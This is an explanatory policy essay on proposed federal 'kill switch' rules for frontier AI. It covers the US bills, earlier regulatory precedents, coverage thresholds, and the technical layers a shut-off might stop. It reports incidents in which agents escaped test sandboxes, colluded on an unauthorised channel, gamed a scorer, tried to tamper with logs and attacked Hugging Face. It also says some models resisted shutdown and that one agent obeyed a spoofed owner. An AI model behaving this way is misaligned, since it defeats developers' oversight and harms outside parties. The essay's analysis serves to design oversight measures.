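# Emergency shut-off standards for advanced AI under federal oversight: design options and precedents

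## What a federal shut-off standard is and why it was proposed

A federal shut-off standard for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a national rule requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a working way to stop those systems in an emergency. A federal agency would write the rule and check that companies comply, and under some proposals it could also order a company to stop. As of early December 2026, the United States has no such rule. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would create all or part of one, but none has become law. In the debate over these bills, the standard is called a "kill switch", a phrase that covers several different arrangements.

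### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. The developer loads the weights onto chips in data centres, which use them to calculate a response to each user's request. This process is called inference. A company can stop inference by ending the processes on its servers or by cutting off users' access. The weights stay in storage, so the company can start the model again later. Anyone else with a copy of the weights can also run the model, so a developer whose weights have been published or stolen cannot stop the copies.

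A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers mostly go by the computing power used to train a model instead.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using accounts, as well as producing text. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) explains why agents are harder to stop than chatbots. A stopped chatbot leaves some text on a screen, but an agent may be working through credentials, cloud services and other software controlled by different companies, so stopping it in one place leaves its activity running in another. Unlike a train or a chemical plant, a sufficiently capable agent may also resist being stopped.

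### Three meanings of "kill switch"

The term "federal shut-off standard" most often refers to a company's duty to be able to stop its own system. The company's shut-off capability is the technical and organisational means of doing so. A law could require that capability and leave every decision about using it to the company.

A halt order, by contrast, is a binding instruction from a public authority to limit, suspend or shut down a system. An authority can issue one whether or not the company has prepared for it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not block only foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models from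 everybody.

Finally, "kill switch" can mean a device that automatically stops a system when some measured condition occurs, without a person deciding at that moment, as a fuse cuts a circuit. AI companies already run partial versions. For Claude Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models, classifiers (programs that sort requests by content) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The main House bill requires no automatic stop. Its shut-off capability and halt orders both depend on somebody noticing the danger, which takes time, and an agent can keep working in the meantime.

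### Four questions for any stopping regime

Perez argues that stopping an AI system is a practice that law and institutions have to organise, and that a switch is only a piece of equipment. Any regime for stopping AI must settle what can be stopped (which he calls "technical affordances"), who may stop it ("interruption authority"), what evidence justifies the stop ("epistemic triggers"), and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence ("epistemic standing").

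His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. It stops the stairs, anyone present may press it, a person in trouble is reason enough, and recognising the trouble takes no expertise. Even this can fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. With an AI agent, each of these points is open to dispute. A stop might act on the model, the agent's permissions or the underlying chips. The developer, a cloud provider or a federal agency might hold the authority. The evidence may consist of logs that only the developer can read, and the decision to stop may then depend on whose knowledge counts.

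To see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, no stop occurred. This figure can't be generalized to all AI use, because a database of harms will tend to miss cases in which somebody intervened early. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, informational, economic and social harms, such as deepfakes or fraud, mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to order it. Cases involving physical harms or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system. A power to order halts would fill the gap in authority, but it would accomplish little for agents without a duty to build the capability to stop them.

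Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

### From California to the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 1047, an early American attempt at a shut-off duty, would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Perez interprets the state AI laws now in force as requiring reporting, assessment or disclosure, but granting no power to interrupt a running system.

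The June directive and a breach that began inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, increased support for the idea in Congress in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model comparable in scale to its product GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

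The agents found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an outside inquiry Greenblatt took part in, reports that within four hours they had developed a universal method of cheating on the test, ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to Perez's account of the published findings, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary. Nobody had asked for the attack, but it grew out of the task OpenAI had set.

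Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own security team and software agents, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, the company discovered its responsibility when it asked to have its credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down at any point, since they were running on its own research infrastructure. But a rule covering only the shut-off switch would have changed little here, because OpenAI had not understood the records it held and did not know there was an attack to stop.

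OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on July 21. Two fuller reports followed on August 26, 37 pages from the company and 91 pages from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, and that alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been several earlier signs of models escaping their test environments and using security flaws, which the company overlooked or did not follow up.

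OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's assessment of its own guardrails. If it is correct, OpenAI had a working detector but was not relying on it where the danger arose, which counts against any standard that applies only to released products.

The outside inquiry was narrow. The full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work by three people on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own disclosures.

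### The bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) came from two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives as their main reason that no law requires the developers of powerful models to maintain a working ability to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. Supporters also made a commercial argument. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, compared the bill to the brakes that let a car go fast, and predicted, without offering evidence, that developers able to shut down their agents would win customers from those who could not.

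The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The rules would apply to companies that offer others a system whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. CISA would consider arranging these measures as a graduated response, from slowing a system to shutting it down, according to the danger. If a "covered incident" occurred, such as a loss of control or interference with a shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue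 a halt order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could petition a federal appeals court or ask the Secretary to reconsider, though asking would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to both the June directive and the July breach, and named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that had escaped. OpenAI later found that an unreleased model was chiefly responsible, which makes the bill a less clear match for the breach. The bill also covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail in a controlled setting), and the breach began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats as unsettled whether the bill would cover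 such a case. Lieu's published text has a print date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters are unlikely to have had this breach in mind when they wrote the exception.

By September, the heads of the companies were themselves asking for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Their appeal was about how fast new capabilities arrive and, as Perez points out, did not address how anyone would stop a system already in operation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found little expectation of action in either party. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

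The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch. The companies would decide whether to use the switch.

Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That objection has force against an open-ended duty on AI in general, but much less against H.R. 9917, whose cost and revenue thresholds would leave out most developers of specialised medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent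 AI, meaning systems that exceed human intelligence, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* reports that Kennedy conceded his bill was imperfect but held that it was necessary.

On September 29, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits.

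### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats then elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. He wants H.R. 9917 passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress convenes on January 3. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not become law before this Congress ends, Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

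Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a broader rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers audits and incident reporting. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because that wording covers internal use and does not require an incident to have happened, it fits the circumstances of the July breach more closely than H.R. 9917 does. Trahan has been reworking the bill, partly to preserve stricter state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1.

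Three days later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that some lawmakers favoured requiring a kill switch, but that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. It also reported that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Fifty-six Senate seats are fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate and the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a shut-off law in the next Congress would also need Republican votes.

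## How the standard is written, whom it covers and what makes it binding

A rule that developers must be able to stop their AI systems can be more or less binding, depending on its form. The least binding form is a public promise, which nobody can enforce, and the most binding is a licence, without which a company may not operate. The intermediate forms are technical standards that an industry sets for itself, industry standards that an agency has copied into its regulations, and rules that an agency writes on its own. The form determines who writes the technical detail, how easily that detail can change, and what a company risks by ignoring the rule.

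### From a promise to a licence

The White House accord is a promise and, as Perez points out, contains nothing on halting an AI system. The companies' own safety policies do little more. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to hold back a model's development or release in various circumstances, but none of their policies covers a model that is already running. Microsoft's general AI standard of 2022 goes further by requiring developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every user. But it assumes that the means of stopping a system exist and does not require anyone to build them.

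Voluntary commitments can carry some weight when the government invokes them. In June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government's leverage came only from voluntary testing agreements, so OpenAI could have refused, but it complied under protest.

A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee, usually dominated by companies, agrees on and publishes for anyone to follow. It gains force when a contract or an insurer requires it, or when a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, is voluntary and includes advice on rolling systems back. The risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards but does not regulate, is also voluntary and calls for mechanisms to deactivate a system.

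An agency can make a consensus standard legally binding by citing it in a regulation, and the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use such standards where practical. This saves the agency from writing technical detail that it may not have the staff to produce. However, the citation applies to only one edition. When the committee revises the standard, the old edition remains law until the agency amends the regulation.

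An agency that issues its own rule controls the text, and a company may operate until the agency shows a violation. Under a licence, the company must satisfy the agency before it begins, as operators of American nuclear reactors must. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed something close to licensing for AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The administration has so far avoided licensing. Its June executive order on frontier models disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

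H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, combines two of these forms. CISA would have 90 days from enactment to issue binding rules, backed by penalties of up to $2 million a day, and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. This order is unusual because advice on how to comply would arrive up to three months after the duty itself. The House text also does not treat following the voluntary standards as proof of compliance. The European Union (EU) links the two more closely by letting companies use its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to demonstrate that they meet binding duties.

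Very few existing laws contain a binding shut-off provision. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven that do, counting a provision as binding if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the capacity to halt to be built into a system. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures on AI services, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

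Only three of these apply to an AI system in operation; the others mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it. The EU act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but gives no public authority the power to use it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but the recipient may decline for good cause. Vietnam's law is the most complete, because the company must act after a serious incident and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall. The Californian provision concerns labelling. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running everywhere else.

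Perez chose the instruments himself and left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities now using AI, so the count is not comprehensive. It still shows that a drafter in Congress would have few models to copy. He describes H.R. 9917 as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

### A device or a result

A rule can require companies to install a specific device or to be able to achieve a specific result. An inspector can easily check for a device, but the rule becomes outdated as the technology changes. A rule about results lets engineers find better methods, but somebody must define the result precisely and measure it.

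American law on stopping machines began with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which specified the result that brakes had to achieve. Interstate railways had to fit enough cars with power brakes that a train's engineer, in words Perez quotes from the statute, "can control its speed". Until then, brakemen had climbed along the roofs of freight cars to turn hand brakes. Congress did not name a manufacturer or a mechanism, though George Westinghouse's air brake was already in service. It also did not say how many cars were enough until 1903, when it set a minimum of half the cars in a train and let the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, raise the figure. The commission eventually raised it to 85 percent.

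Like the railway law as it stood in 1893, H.R. 9917 lists required results, such as stopping inference or shutting the system down, but attaches no numbers to them. A company that needed a day to stop its model would arguably comply. The bill also leaves unclear how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. California's vetoed SB 1047 was somewhat more exact. It required developers to be able to "promptly" enact a full shutdown, including of the training run and of altered copies of the model under their control. CISA could set time limits and define shutdown in its rules, but H.R. 9917 does not instruct it to.

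### Positive train control and the 90-day deadline

The railways' more recent experience is relevant to how fast a company can comply. Positive train control is equipment that compares a train's position and speed with the limits ahead and applies the brakes if the engineer does not. Federal accident investigators had urged something like it for decades. In September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress mandated positive train control by the end of 2015.

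The law required equipment that would prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position, but it let the railways choose the technology. Because they run on one another's tracks, each company's locomotives had to work with every other company's signals. The railways also needed radio spectrum, thousands of antennas and software that nobody had used on such a scale.

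By 2015 most railways were far behind. Several warned that they would suspend passenger trains and shipments of toxic chemicals when the deadline passed, because running them would be illegal. Congress moved the date to 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had met certain milestones. The Federal Railroad Administration announced in December 2020, twelve years after the mandate, that the work was complete. Investigators concluded that the equipment would have prevented a crash in Philadelphia in May 2015, when an Amtrak train entered a curve at more than twice the speed limit and eight people died.

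AI developers start from a better position than the railways did, since they already control the servers on which their models run. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer, although no statute had required it to prepare for doing so. Ninety days may therefore be enough for a rule that requires only this kind of complete withdrawal. Stopping an agent that works through other companies' accounts and cloud services is closer to the railways' problem, because one developer cannot build the whole shut-off alone. The 2015 extension also shows that a regulator can hardly punish a missed deadline by shutting down a service that has become essential.

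### Which companies and which systems

H.R. 9917 covers companies that offer others a system that passes both of two thresholds: $100 million of computing and $500 million of revenue in the previous year. The bill values computing at prevailing U.S. cloud computing prices and counts affiliates' revenue. It also covers companies whose products incorporate such a system, but exempts companies that offer one only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

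Other laws measure computing power in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, so comparing the computing test with them requires converting its $100 million into operations. Cloud companies rent out the chips used for training, called graphics processing units (GPUs), by the hour. If Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours. That price is an assumption; the bill leaves the official figure to the Secretary of Homeland Security. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A large training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Fifty million GPU-hours would then yield about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

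California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, draws its line at 10²⁶ operations. So at $2 an hour the House bill would catch a model trained with about 30 percent less computing than California's threshold requires. The comparison changes with the price:

| Assumed price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $100 million | Training operations | Cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $281 million |
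| $2.00 | 50 million | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | $140 million |
| $1.42 | 70 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| $1.00 | 100 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | $70 million |

The federal and California thresholds are equal when a chip rents for about $1.42 an hour. Below that price, a model must be larger to meet the federal dollar test than to be covered in California. A chip that did twice the work for the same rent would have the same effect as halving the price. As computing gets cheaper, the federal threshold therefore rises without any amendment to the law, and a model of a given size becomes less likely to be covered. A threshold set as a fixed number of operations covers more companies over time, because more of them can afford to reach it each year. Neither measure accounts for better training methods, which let developers build an equally capable model with less computing.

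The wording of H.R. 9917 leaves two further gaps. The bill refers to the "prevailing" price without giving a date, so a covered model might later drop out of the law because chips had become cheaper. SB 1047, which also used a $100 million figure alongside its 10²⁶ threshold, fixed the price at the start of training. H.R. 9917 also counts computing used to *develop* a system, which could mean the final training run alone or every experiment that led up to it. The difference could be large for a company that tries many designs before settling on one.

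CISA would have to revise the definitions every year, taking into account what systems can do and how their developers release the weights. It could close these gaps or widen them. Under the rival *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), officials must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. They must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these would usually be a reason to lower a threshold.

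The revenue test in H.R. 9917 may exempt a new model in its first year. If each model counts as a separate system, a model released this autumn would have no revenue from last year, however much it earns now. The duty would then begin only after the developer had been selling the model for months, and those first months are when the developer knows least about how it behaves. CISA could prevent this by treating successive models as one product, but it would be safer for the bill to require this.

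The requirement to offer the system to others excludes models that a company uses only internally, like the research model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale would also be exempt. A developer that only publishes its weights for others to download would probably be exempt too. However, the bill can cover a company that has never trained a model, if it earns enough from a product built on someone else's model. Such a company can cut off its own customers but may be unable to stop the underlying model.

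The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers have heavier duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. An earlier version, in Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, defined large developers by revenue of more than $500 million. The newer test is a better measure of danger, since a company can spend heavily on a powerful model well before it sells anything.

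According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model would apply even to developers in the lowest tier. But the summary mentions no duty to maintain a shut-off capability, so the Secretary could order a halt that a developer had never prepared to carry out. H.R. 9917 imposes that duty but covers fewer developers.

### Whether a mandate becomes a ceiling

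Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objects to a mandated kill switch in any form. He warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a mandate can set a "lowest common denominator" for the industry, with companies doing only enough to satisfy the government when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

Federal regulation of offshore drilling inherited the weaknesses of the industry standards it relied on. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers, the federal regulator had adopted dozens of standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), including one on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The API was also the oil industry's main lobbying organisation, and the presidential commission on the spill concluded in January 2011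 that this lobbying role had compromised its work on standards. The commission cited an industry representative's complaint that the API's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet.

Thierer uses the same phrase, but the commission was describing a standard that companies had written for themselves. Making that standard law spread the problem and gave it official approval. The case therefore counts most heavily against copying an AI industry standard into federal rules without the expertise to judge it, and H.R. 9917's short deadline could push CISA to do that.

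The commission cited the nuclear industry as a better example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies operating American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant and grade its performance. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces the legal minimum, but this federal mandate has not stopped the companies from holding one another to a higher standard through INPO.

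INPO relied on government enforcement as well as peer pressure. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the senior management, and the board did. INPO's private warnings had far more effect once the regulator had shown that it would act.

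It is uncertain whether AI companies could run such a body. Like reactor operators, they are few in number, and a disaster at one would damage them all. But American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies with little reason to hide their methods from one another. AI developers compete directly and guard their research, as oil companies do. After the spill, the oil industry set up its own safety centre inside the API, the arrangement the commission had warned against.

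The FRONTIER Act would create a different kind of private inspector. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one. An inspector would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter directly to the Secretary, although the developer would still be its client. Congress's audit office would also be asked to report annually on whether the inspectors remain independent.

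Used against H.R. 9917, Thierer's objection also assumes that developers compete on shut-offs and that a mandate would suppress this competition. The corporate policies that Perez examined suggest otherwise, since none requires a way to stop a running model. The railways had decades to compete on automatic train control, yet most of their track still lacked it in 2008. Reason adds the example of commercial drones, blaming China's dominance of the market on years of American approvals and paperwork. That example concerns permission in advance, so it is stronger evidence against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill than against a duty to maintain a working shut-off.

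His objection does suggest how to write the rule. A minimum is less likely to become a ceiling if the regulator can raise it, as it did with train brakes, and if the companies do not control its text. H.R. 9917 meets both conditions on paper because CISA would write the rules each year. But CISA would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to set a demanding standard.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

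A federal statute can override states' own AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The federal standard can be a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. H.R. 9917 has no general pre-emption clause; it overrides state law only to shield companies' confidential submissions from open-records requests. State rules on shutting down AI would ordinarily remain in force unless they conflicted with the federal duty.

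The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, leans towards a ceiling on state rules. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names its targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill would preserve general laws, protections for minors, and state rules for those who use AI. A duty to be able to shut a model down falls in none of the three areas, so on a plain reading a state could still pass a shut-off law like SB 1047. A developer would probably argue in court, however, that the federal scheme left no room for one.

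The companies' argument for a single standard is mainly about cost and confusion. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, by Keith (2026), reports a warning from Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association that states could define the same AI product differently and that small firms would bear the heaviest burden. His association claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

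OpenAI has suggested a compromise it calls "reverse federalism", in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *MARKUP: Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The state laws now in force contain no shut-off duty, so federal law would have little to codify on that point.

The administration also makes a constitutional argument. In its March legislative framework, it argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It has also opposed individual state bills, including Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. The White House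 told the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress has shown little enthusiasm for a ceiling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act proposed a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, wrote to Congress demanding that the freeze be removed, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Fiefia, who signed the letter, called three years "a lifetime in AI". That objection is strong for shut-offs, because a freeze would prevent states from responding if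 a new kind of agent proved harder to stop than Congress had expected.

Democrats have since moved towards making the federal standard a floor. On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but would reject a bill that makes the federal standard a ceiling. He is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a floor. AP reported that, as of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal law should pre-empt state laws at all.

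Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises a difficulty with a federal floor, which is that somebody must decide which state laws are more protective. The answer may be fairly obvious for audits or incident reports, since a shorter deadline or a fuller report gives the public more protection. It is harder for shut-offs. A state might require a model to stop within a minute, while a federal rule allowed an hour so that hospitals and power companies could switch to a backup. The state rule would protect people better if the model were attacking other systems, but it would leave those who depended on the model less time to prepare for its loss.

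A state's demands would also be hard to confine to that state. A developer that builds a shut-off to satisfy California can use it for customers everywhere, so a strict duty to have one spreads without much harm to other states. But a Californian halt order would force a developer to stop its model nationwide if it could not separate Californians from other users, just as Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in June. The case for a single national authority is therefore stronger for halt orders than for the duty to build a shut-off.

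## What the shut-off must be able to stop

A rule that requires a shut-off has to specify what the shut-off stops. For an agent, this has to include more than the model, because the model does not act by itself. When a user tells an agent to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a separate program that holds the password to the email account sends the email. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so revoking its password or closing its connection will stop it from acting, whatever the model produces.

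Some models have resisted being stopped, so the shut-off should not depend on the model's cooperation. A model can also obey the wrong person. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges just by changing his display name to match the owner's. Reliable controls have to sit outside the model, where several companies may hold them.

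### From one account to a whole data centre

The narrowest way to stop an AI service is to suspend one account. The developer or a cloud company that resells access to the model can do this. The service checks the account at each request, so a suspension usually takes effect within seconds or minutes, though an answer in progress may finish. Other customers are unaffected, but the person behind the account can open another or switch to a different company's model.

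Suspending a pattern of use, such as every attempt to probe a certain kind of server, takes more work because the requests may come from many accounts. The developer needs a classifier that recognises the pattern, and it will miss some harmful requests and block some innocent ones.

A developer can also disable one capability for all users, for example by refusing all cybersecurity requests or removing the model's access to a web browser. This can take minutes if the control already exists, but building a new one takes longer. After the June directive, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass that had worried the government, and access returned on June 30, eighteen days after the company withdrew the models. Some of that time presumably went on negotiation, so the engineering may have been quicker. Disabling a capability keeps the rest of the service running, but legitimate users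 lose it too, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own systems. An agent may also still find another way to reach the same result.

An agent's credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let its program use other systems. The business that deploys the agent normally controls them, as do the companies whose systems they open. Revoking a key can work within seconds, but many services issue temporary passes that stay valid until they expire, often an hour later. Perez notes that if the agent loses one tool, its program may retry, substitute another or find a different channel. Jobs the agent has already started usually continue after the key is revoked. Revoking it mainly disrupts the deploying business, especially if its other software shares the same key. That business can also shut down the server that runs the agent's program, though somebody may restart the program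 elsewhere.

If the developer stops all inference, the model answers nobody. The developer can do this alone on its own servers but may need a cloud company's help where that company also hosts the model. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June. That was a deadline, so it does not show how fast a prepared company could act. After inference stops, agents' programs keep running on their own servers, and they still have their keys and their last instructions to carry out. Stopping inference also disrupts every customer at once, and Perez says hundreds of millions used the service at issue in June.

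A cloud company can withhold its chips by suspending a developer's account or refusing to allocate processors to it, even if the developer would not stop the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this as possible today, but with two large gaps. A customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and a cloud company has no control over chips that a developer keeps on its own premises. Cloud companies may also not know who their customers are. A 2023 executive order sought to make them verify foreign customers' identities and report when foreigners trained large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Withdrawing chips also stops everything else running on them, including work unrelated to the danger.

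Finally, the operator of a data centre can cut its power. This stops the chips almost at once, along with everything else in the building on the same supply, which might include a hospital's records or a bank's payments. An electricity company can cut the supply from outside, but data centres have backup batteries and generators, so an effective cut has to come from inside. Perez warns that a power cut may corrupt the logs investigators would need afterwards. It may also fail to stop the service, because companies design large online services to survive the loss of one site, and another data centre may take over the traffic automatically.

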